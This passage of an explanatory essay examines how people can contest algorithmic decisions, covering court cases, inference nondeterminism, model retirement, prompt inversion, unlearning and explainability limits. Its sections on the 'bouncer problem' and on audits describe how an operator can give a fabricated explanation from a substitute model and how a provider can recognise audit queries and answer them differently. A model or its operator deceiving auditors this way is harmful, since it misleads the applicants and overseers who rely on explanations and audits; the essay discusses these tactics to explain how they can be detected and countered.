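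The police also offered figures from an officer who had reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the system raised 290 alerts. Of these, 208 were false, 124 for men and 84 for women, and the officer saw no sign of bias. The judges found this insufficient because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. The system had deleted almost all the faces immediately to protect privacy. If 20,000 men and 20,000 women had passed, false alerts would have been more common among men, but if 30,000 men and 10,000 women had passed, they would have been twice as common among women.

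The police therefore lacked some information because NEC refused to disclose it, and other information because it had been deliberately deleted. The Court of Appeal accepted that the police could not have the deleted data, and said that the equality duty "does not require the impossible". The duty does require reasonable steps to find out what is not yet known. The police had never tried to establish, either directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not enable the police to discharge their own duty, which they could not delegate.

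The court declared that the police had failed to comply with the duty. It did not find the software biased or order NEC to disclose anything. Its reference to independent verification suggests that the police could have worked around the refusal, for instance by running the software on photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity the testers knew. Jain would have wanted more, since he regarded statistics about the training data as the minimum. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) read the case as deciding whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm, and under this duty it was the government.

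### Scores that no teacher could recalculate

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered teacher scores calculated by a software company, SAS, which kept its method secret from both the school district and the teachers. The scores measured how much pupils' test results had grown compared with the state average, and the district used them as part of its teacher ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it amended its policy so that a low score could be a reason for not renewing a contract.

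SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not disclose them to the district or the teachers. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores, and that any teacher who tried to replicate her own would fail. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so checking one required the data behind all of them as well as the code. A difference of 0.02 points could change a teacher's rating, since −1.99 and −2.01 fell into different categories.

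When asked why it couldn't recalculate one teacher's score, the district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might also change everyone else's results. By the test, this too was a refusal, because the obstacle was the district's budget rather than a limit on what could be computed.

The teachers relied on *Banks*, an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. SAS still had all the information, but the judge applied the same principle because the effect on the person trying to challenge the result was identical.

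The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim, holding on the evidence before him that they had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correctly calculated. This let the claim proceed but did not decide it. He dismissed their other claims. One was that the scores were an irrational measure of teaching, which he rejected because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He also declined to make SAS disclose its secrets. Where secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, he wrote, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

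These teachers wanted something close to a replay. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas treated the chance to find an error as part of the minimum a public employer must provide, while the European judges in the phone contract case did not give CK a general right to check her explanation. But the American rule comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains the state, so a person refused by a private bank cannot rely on it.

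### Why one explanation cannot show that it is true

NEC and SAS said openly that they were withholding information. A less candid bank could say that its network is too complex to explain when it would rather not explain it, or claim confidentiality to hide that it lost the records. The applicant cannot check either claim, but a court or authority that inspects the material in private can. This is one advantage of EU law's procedure for trade secrets.

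The operator of an AI system can also invent an explanation. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that someone dealing with a remote system cannot detect this from a single explanation. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

Suppose the bank's network uses nationality and the bank wants to hide this. Let *d* be the applicant's nationality and *l* all her other entries.

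1. The network *C* uses both to reach its decision, *y* = *C*(*l*, *d*), which is a refusal.
2. The bank builds a second model, *C*′, that uses only *l* and gives the same result for her, so that *C*′(*l*) = *y*.
3. It works out an accurate explanation of *C*′, such as a missed payment, and sends it to her with the decision from *C*.
4. She can check that she did miss a payment and that the reason fits a refusal. Both checks succeed. She cannot check whether the same reason leads to a refusal for everyone else.

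A suitable *C*′ always exists. A crude one refuses anybody with exactly her entries and approves everyone else. Less crude ones are easy to find. Every model that ignores nationality has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses her, so half of all such models are suitable. Le Merrer and Trédan give a simple method for decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. The bank deletes each question about nationality and keeps the branch her answer would have led to.

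Making more than one query can expose the deception. If *C* uses nationality, there must be two possible applicants who have the same *l* but different nationalities and receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair. A model that ignores nationality can never produce such a pair, so finding one proves that *C* uses it. An auditor who finds none can't rule out deception without trying every combination, and real systems have far too many. The method also misses indirect discrimination, because a model that infers nationality from a postcode counts as legitimate under their definition.

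The researchers tested how hard the search is on a public set of 1,000 German bank customers with 24 features each. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk, then replaced four sensitive features of one customer (employment, sex and status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) with those of another. Changing all four altered the prediction in 4.25% of cases, and changing only sex and status altered it in 0.27%. They reported that 99% confidence would require 160 and 2,555 pairs respectively, but those counts correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would take about 107 and 1,704. Either way, a loan applicant cannot send the bank a hundred invented applications, and a bank that noticed them could block her.

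The proof depends on the applicant being outside the system. An inspector with a copy of the small network could change the nationality entry and rerun the network. She could also check the fifty weights that lead from that entry into the first layer. If all of them are zero, the entry has no effect on the decision. Applicants may find an incoherent pair by pooling and comparing their cases. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest cryptographic proof that the explanation is genuine. Each case calls for some assurance that the decision and the explanation came from the same model.

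### Audits that the provider can see coming

An auditor who is allowed to send many queries is better placed than an applicant, but a provider that recognises the queries can answer them differently from ordinary requests. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found.

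They also calculate how few answers a provider must change to cheat its way through an audit. Suppose the auditor compares approval rates for two groups and tolerates a difference of up to ε. If the true difference is *d*, the provider must change at least (*d* − ε) × *n* answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally and a true difference that exceeds ε by 0.01, this comes to two answers. To detect changed answers, the auditor can plant queries to which she already knows the ordinary answer. But if 20 of the 400 queries are planted, the chance of catching a provider that changes two answers is under 10%.

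They propose having the provider answer a much larger set of queries and commit to its answers in advance. The auditor then reads only the answers she needs, using private information retrieval, a method for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones. Since the provider does not know which answers count, it would have to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which makes the planted queries more likely to expose it. The method requires no change to the model.

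*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) relies instead on what the auditor already knows, since she can recognise a manipulated set of answers only if she knows roughly what answers to expect. Godinot and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the provider learns exactly what she expects. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the risk that an auditor colludes with the company. All these audits measure how a system treats groups. They might show that a bank approves fewer foreigners, but they would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her.

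### Proving a computation without revealing it

Cryptography can let someone check a computation without seeing it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations use this to show they had applied the same fixed rule to everyone, even if the rule stayed secret.

The bank would first publish a commitment, which is a short code computed from its network's weights and a random number. Outsiders cannot work back from the code to the weights, and the bank cannot later claim to have used different weights, because those would give a different code. When the network scores an applicant, the bank adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it shows that weights matching the published code turn the applicant's twenty entries into a score of 0.61. The proof covers every step of the calculation,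 and a reader can check it without seeing the weights or repeating the work, so it does much of what a replay would do.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing such a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. For the small network's 3,550 multiplications, that is a few million operations, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Proving a language model's calculations is much harder. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model makes about one pass for each token it writes, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

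Proofs have since become faster to produce. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a study of how to prove that a model was trained as claimed, proving time for a 512-token test ranged from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are not directly comparable with the older figures, because they cover only the operations that the method handles and because processing 512 given tokens in one pass takes less work than generating 512 new ones. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work in parallel, and each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes.

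Anchuri and colleagues reduce the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample. The provider commits to every intermediate result. The verifier picks a random unit in the output layer, checks its value against the committed weights and the earlier results that fed into it, moves to one of those earlier units, and repeats the check back to the input. Checking isolated units works poorly because substituting another model tends to cause discrepancies only in the late layers. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently, but perhaps not one that has been slightly altered. Each check also reveals some of the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues discuss possible ways to keep the model secret as well, and expect these would still be much faster than existing proofs.

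Even with a perfect proof of this kind, the applicant would not know why her score was 0.61 or what she could change. The proof would not show that the credit bureau's data about her were correct, or that the network was lawful and well designed. To rule out the substitution that Le Merrer and Trédan describe, the bank would also have to prove that it computed the stated reason from the same committed network. In Houston, a proof could have shown the teachers that SAS ran its program as written, but not that the test results it used were correct.

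Other protocols prove properties of a model rather than of single results. Godinot and colleagues list proofs that a decision tree was fairly trained, and certificates of fairness for the data a system receives in use. They note that such methods usually need the provider's active cooperation. A provider that will not explain its system may also refuse to prove anything about it, and then, again, only an order or a contract term can compel it.

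## Loss: when the records no longer determine what happened

If a bank deletes its only log, no court order can recover it. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can reveal, gives an exact test of whether the remaining records still determine what happened. It also shows how little the bank needed to record to prevent the loss.

### How many bits are missing

Let *E* be the true history of a decision and *R* everything that survives of it. The uncertainty about *E* that remains for someone who knows *R* is the conditional entropy:

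*H*(*E*|*R*) = −Σ *P*(*e*, *r*) log₂ *P*(*e*|*r*)

The sum runs over every possible history *e* and record *r*. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An investigator can always recover the history with certainty only if *H*(*E*|*R*) is zero, meaning that every record that could survive is compatible with just one history.

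Suppose the bank's agent refused a loan in March. That month the bank was running two versions of the language model, two versions of the prompt and two sets of policy documents. It assigned applications to them at random and did not log the assignments. The only surviving record is a one-line refusal that every combination was equally likely to produce. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, each with a probability of 1/8, so *H*(*E*|*R*) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An investigator's best guess has a one in eight chance of being right. If the software had stored three bits with each refusal, one for each choice, the investigator could tell exactly which combination was used.

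Less information is missing when some histories are more likely than others. If the bank had sent nine in ten applications to the newer model, the uncertainty about which model it used would be 0.47 bits instead of 1. The total would fall to 2.47 bits, and the best guess at the full history would be right 22.5% of the time.

Later analysis of *R* cannot reduce the shortfall. If someone computes a result *Z* from *R* alone, then *H*(*E*|*Z*) is at least as large as *H*(*E*|*R*), by the data-processing inequality. This holds whether *Z* is an expert's report or the output of a much more capable AI system. An expert can still find information already in *R*. For example, if the bank had kept a two-page memo quoting a sentence that appears in only one of the two policy sets, the memo would show which set the agent used. A log on the provider's server enlarges *R*, because nobody computed it from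 *R*, so an investigator should find out who else kept records before concluding that the history is lost.

The applicant may not need the whole history either. If all eight combinations would have led to a refusal because of her missed payment, the bank can give her the main reason even though its record is incomplete. The test should therefore be whether the records determine the answer to her question, rather than everything that happened.

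### Why the same request can produce a different answer

If a detailed memo survives, and the bank still has both models, both prompts and both document sets, it could try all eight combinations and see which one reproduces the memo. This works only if the same inputs always give the same output. They practically do for the small neural network, because running the saved weights on the saved inputs gives 0.61 again, and a difference in the tenth decimal place would not move the score across the threshold of 0.5.

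A language model is harder to replay. It computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. The software generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so logging the seed should make the choices repeatable. But standard software can still choose differently when it processes requests in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for SGLang, a program for running language models, that gives each request its own seed and ensures that the same input and seed always yield the same choice.

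Even at temperature zero, rounding can change a model's answer. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, split long sums among many parallel units, and the split determines the order of addition.

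These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one model on the same question. Where the answers diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run took its most probable word, and the rest of its answer continued from there.

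Researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, which differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was especially unstable on a mathematics competition, AIME'24. Across the configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer shifts accuracy by about 3 percentage points. These runs used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero on this test, though small ones remained on others.

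Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), reporting that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same bits every time. The output varies because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many there are. The output therefore depends on how busy the server was. For a bank that rents its model, the number of requests from other customers is an input to the loan decision, and only the provider can log it.

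The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". At these frequencies, a replay would match a given original less than 8% of the time. When the company replaced the programs that do the GPU's arithmetic, known as kernels, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

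If replaying a bank's log reproduces the memo exactly, that is strong evidence that the log is right, because a different model or prompt would be very unlikely to produce the same thousand tokens. A mismatch proves little unless the provider runs the model in a repeatable mode. In either case, the memo itself is not lost if the bank saved it.

### The price of a repeatable run

Repeatable runs are slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after one improvement, which is 61.5% slower than normal. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%, but still recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

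Making one customer's answer repeatable can also slow down responses to other customers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then recomputes it a short stretch at a time in a batch of fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the system skips the check for requests that don't need repeatability.

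Another approach keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. The reported output is 15% to 324% higher than with kernels that work the same way at every batch size, which had cut output by up to 74%. The extra expense is therefore falling, and a bank could probably afford it for loan decisions. A bank that rents its model can use this method only if the provider offers it.

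Software that advertises a deterministic mode does not always deliver one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts a mode as deterministic only if, with the model and configuration fixed, the same prompt and the same initial state of the random choices always give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token. The paper tests the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, in four configurations. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. When the software split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. A mismatch in the last bit need not change any word of the output, so this test is stricter than most disputes would require.

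Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It comes with a machine-checked proof, which assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti runs on a single GPU, and the guarantee does not extend to other hardware, number formats or compiler versions. Qin and colleagues also point out that a system can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, since a program that always returned zeros would meet their definition.

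Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions and obtained bit-identical results across three types of Nvidia GPU. Their method ran at 1.17 to 3.1 times the speed of the earlier 32-bit method by Yuan and colleagues. It guarantees identical results only for the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

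The same tests revealed an unlogged input, the current date, which Llama-3.2's software inserts into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs. Without the date change, none would have. If a bank logs its prompt before the software adds the date, its log will look complete but lack the date. If the entry has a time stamp, though, the date can be worked out from it, so by the entropy test nothing is missing.

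### Withdrawn models

A replay also needs the original model, and providers regularly withdraw models. OpenAI lists a model as "shutdown" when it no longer accepts requests through the standard service. *Deprecation notice*, a message to developers, set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several models, including gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11, 16 months after the date in that model's name. If an American lender used that model to refuse a loan on the model's last day, Regulation B would require the lender to keep the file for another 25 months, but the lender could not rerun the decision.

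Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. But Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models for comparative studies, and says Anthropic hopes to make past models available again. As long as the weights exist, an order or a contract could still get the bank its replay, so the bank has been refused the replay but has not lost it. It would lose it if the provider deleted the weights, or the software and settings that ran them. A bank that uses a model with public weights can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy.

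### What a language model's internal states preserve

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model as a whole preserves its prompt, even though several of its components discard information when taken separately. One component, for example, rescales its input so that a list of numbers and its double come out practically the same. The proof counters the more sweeping claim that neural networks destroy their inputs, so that nobody could work back from a network to what it was given.

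As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. The theorem concerns the final hidden state of the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. It holds that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states, which is what "injective" means. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts, and let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their final states in a model with weights θ. The model's components are all real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is *h*.
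2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has a probability of zero of landing on it.
3. *h* is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. One way is to make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.
4. Training starts from random weights, which miss the thin set with probability one. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but cannot squash a solid region of it onto a thin set. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

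The experiments agree with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical states among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

They then recovered prompts with a method called SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. The first token's state depends on that token alone, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed state. It then uses the tokens already recovered to find the next one in the same way. In a test on GPT-2, a small model, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. Recovery from the last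 token's state alone is possible in principle, but they offer no efficient method for it.

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so some long prompts must share a final state. A final state made up of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once they are longer than about 3,900 tokens. Most of the prompts that share a state would be gibberish, and perhaps nobody will ever come across two of them. SipIt avoids this problem because it uses a separate state for every token.

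The decision preserves far less information about the prompt than the hidden states do. An approval or refusal carries at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so identifying one takes about 150 bits. Vast numbers of different applications must therefore lead to the same refusal, and no method can tell from the refusal alone which one did. A long memo contains much more information, but existing methods that reconstruct prompts from a model's outputs usually recover them only approximately.

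A bank that deleted its prompts can't rely on the theorem to recover them unless it saved the hidden states. It probably wouldn't have saved only those, because at 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each they take up about eight kilobytes per token, while the text takes up only a few bytes. Nikolaou and colleagues think the theorem matters in practice mainly for privacy, since anyone who stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text and should protect it accordingly. By the same reasoning, a bank that must delete an applicant's data has to delete these states too.

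### Different training data, same weights

Last, an applicant might ask which training text led to the decision, and the weights are a poor record of that. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights holds 112 billion bits. If the provider trained it on a trillion tokens of text, that is about a ninth of a bit per token, much less than any known method needs to store text. The model may reproduce some passages word for word, but it cannot contain all of them.

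Different datasets can even produce exactly the same weights. Training usually takes a small batch of records, works out how the weights should change to fit each record better, and applies the average of these changes. For example, a model might have one weight, *w*, that moves halfway towards the average of two records at each step. If *w* starts at 0, the records 2 and 4 move it to 1.5, and so do the records 1 and 5, because both pairs average 3. Someone who sees only the weights, even after every step, cannot tell which pair the trainer used.

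Anvith Thudi and colleagues studied this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Unlearning means removing the influence of certain data from a trained model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete her records. They use "forging" to mean replacing one dataset with another that leads to the same weights, and prove that examples exist for ordinary training in small batches, under realistic assumptions about how the data were collected. If a model trained with a person's records has the same weights as one trained without them, an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the company removed her data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure rather than the finished model.

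A training log would supply the missing information if it listed the records in each batch, their order, the seeds, the software versions and the settings. Someone could then repeat the training. LMSYS reports that two separate runs of a form of later training on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, produced identical curves once the team had made every step deterministic. Repeating the whole training of a large model would cost about as much as the original training. It also would not prove the log true, because a forged log can lead to the same weights. The provider would have to make the log tamper-evident during training, so that later changes could be detected.

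### What attribution tools can show

Even a complete and accurate log lists only the data that went in. To find out whether one past loan led the network to refuse the applicant, the bank would have to retrain the network without that loan and compare the scores. It could do this for a small network, even for thousands of loans in turn. But training starts from random weights, so the scores from two runs on the same data may differ by more than the effect of one loan, and the bank would need to average over many runs. Also, if two past loans are almost identical, removing either one may not change the score, although removing both would.

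Retraining a large language model without each document in turn is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect of removing a document. *TRAK* (2023) presents one such method and tests it on "fact tracing", the search for the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The test uses facts that a language model gets right only after further training on a set of short texts. The method must then find the texts that express each fact. This is a reasonable test of whether a tool finds relevant texts, but the model did not necessarily learn a fact from a text that expresses it. It may have learned parts of the fact from several texts and combined them.

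Other tools look for matching text instead of estimating causes. The best known, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the tool first splits the model's answer into tokens. For each token that begins a word, it searches an index of the training data for the longest passage that matches the answer exactly from that token on. It then adjusts the ends of the matches to avoid cutting words in half, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it finds phrases such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

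*Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates the result by describing it as attribution of memorised content. A match proves that the words were in the training data, and a long, unusual match makes copying likely, but neither shows that the model would have written something else without that document. A stock phrase in a loan memo, such as "high debt relative to income", might match thousands of documents without explaining why the agent recommended refusal. The tool also needs the complete training data, so outsiders cannot use it on a model whose provider keeps that data secret.

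The absence of a match is weak evidence too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method, HST, on seven-token passages because they rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST on a 100-point measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Paraphrasing would presumably have the same effect on ordinary prose, so a model can draw on a document without OLMoTrace finding it.

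### Differential privacy, a loss by design

Sometimes an organisation wants to make training data untraceable. The facial recognition software in South Wales deleted the faces of passers-by to protect their privacy. Differential privacy serves the same purpose by adding carefully measured random noise to a computation, such as the training of a model. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

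*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

The smaller the privacy parameter ε, the less the output can depend on any one record. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the bank used a certain customer's loan for training. Seeing the output can multiply or divide those odds by at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.105. Her estimate can therefore rise to at most 1.105/2.105, or about 52.5%, and fall to no less than about 47.5%. At least 0.998 bits of her original one bit of uncertainty remain.

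If the output is the network's weights, the limit also applies to everything anyone later computes from them, including every loan decision, because of the data-processing inequality. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows, and the same belief could reach 73% when ε is 1 and 99.3% when ε is 5. It also weakens for a customer with several records, since ten loans at an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1.

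Under such a guarantee, no examination of the network can reliably show whether a particular past loan was in the training data. But it also limits how much that loan could have mattered. If the applicant's chance of refusal was 60% when the bank trained with the loan, it would have been at least 54% without it. The guarantee restricts only what people can learn from the network, so a bank that has kept its list of training records can still look up whether a customer's loan is on it.

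## Why a short explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere

A bank that has kept all its records and withholds nothing may still be unable to explain why it refused an applicant. It could give her all 3,651 numbers in its neural network, which describe the network's behaviour completely, but she would learn nothing from them. Someone has to shorten the description, and two recent papers offer proofs that this must make it less accurate if the model is complex enough. Both conclude that regulators cannot expect simple explanations of powerful systems to be perfectly faithful. It is less clear how far the proofs apply to an explanation of a single refusal.

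### The shortest program

Both papers measure complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

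The measure also works for decision rules. Suppose the bank's form consisted of twenty yes-or-no questions. There would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applications, and a table with an approval or refusal for each would take up the same number of bits. If the rule is "refuse anyone who has missed a payment", a very short program can fill in the whole table. Most tables have no such rule. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, so there are too few short programs to produce every possible table. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

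Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A more serious drawback is that no general method can calculate the complexity. Anyone can show that an object's complexity is at most 500 bits by writing a 500-bit program that outputs it, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

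### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function *f* that gives an output for every possible input. An explanation is another function, *g*, which also gives an output for every input but is simple enough for people to understand. *K*(*f*) and *K*(*g*) are their Kolmogorov complexities. The central theorem is that if *g* is simpler than *f*, there is at least one input for which they give different outputs. The proof is by contradiction:

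1. Suppose *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*), but *g* and *f* agree on every input.
2. The shortest program for *g* then also computes *f*.
3. *K*(*f*) therefore cannot be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

Rao requires *g* to be simpler by a fixed margin, but the argument works without one if both functions use the same programming language.

The proof is correct, but it mostly spells out what "shortest" means. A perfect explanation therefore needs *K*(*f*) bits, which can be a small number even for a large model. At 32 bits each, the small network's 3,651 numbers take up 116,832 bits, so its complexity is at most that plus the length of a short program for the arithmetic. If the trained network's decisions depended only on missed payments, its complexity would be tiny, and one line would describe every decision perfectly. The theorem matters only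 for models with no such short description, and these are hard to identify because nobody can calculate *K*(*f*) in general.

### A three-way choice for regulators

Rao turns the theorem into a test for regulations. Let δ be the error a regulator will tolerate, and κ(δ) the complexity of the simplest explanation of the model that stays within that error. If the regulator also limits explanations to *k* bits, a bank can comply only if *k* ≥ κ(δ). The pairs of *k* and δ that satisfy this condition form the model's "regulatory feasibility region". An industry-wide standard must lie inside the region of every model the industry uses, so it becomes harder to set as the models become more varied.

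From this he derives what he calls a regulatory impossibility result. He argues that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. If regulators do not restrict capabilities, *K*(*f*) can grow beyond what a person could take in. Any explanation that people can understand is then simpler than the model, so it must be wrong somewhere. He adds that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows. Regulators can respond by limiting the complexity of models, tolerating some error, or accepting that people will not understand the models.

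A capable program can be simple, however. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. That measure ignores running time, and the program would never finish its first move. A ban on complex models would still probably rule out many capable ones, since no one has found a short program that writes good loan memos.

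### How much error there has to be

The claim about negligible error is the weakest part of the argument. The proof relies on a lower bound on the worst error over all inputs. This bound is the smallest amount by which any single output could change, and it does not grow with the gap in complexity between the model and the explanation.

When a model approves or refuses applications and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, an explanation's worst error is 1 whether it is wrong about one application or half a million. When the model produces a risk score, the worst error that the theorem requires is close to zero. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.61 are about 0.00000006 apart, so an explanation could get every score right to six decimal places without contradicting the theorem, and most regulators would call the remaining error negligible.

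A regulator may care more about average error, which can be small even when the explanation is much simpler than the model. Suppose a model refuses everyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else, except that it does the opposite for 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applications, chosen at random. Specifying those 1,000 takes about 11,500 bits, and almost any such choice has no shorter description. The explanation "it refuses anyone who has missed a payment" is therefore thousands of bits simpler than the model, but it is wrong for fewer than one in a thousand possible applications. That one line would satisfy a regulation that allows an average error of 0.1%, but meeting one that allows no error would take about 11,500 more bits.

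Rao offers a theorem under which the error would grow with the model's complexity, as *C*(*f*)^α × *C*(*g*)^−β, where *C* is a practical measure of complexity and α and β are positive constants. The theorem cannot be right for approvals and refusals, because their error never exceeds 1, while *C*(*f*)^α has no upper limit. The proof seems to have a sign error in an exponent. Rao argues that the smallest difference between outputs shrinks as models become more complex, in proportion to *C*(*f*)^−γ, but then uses *C*(*f*)^γ.

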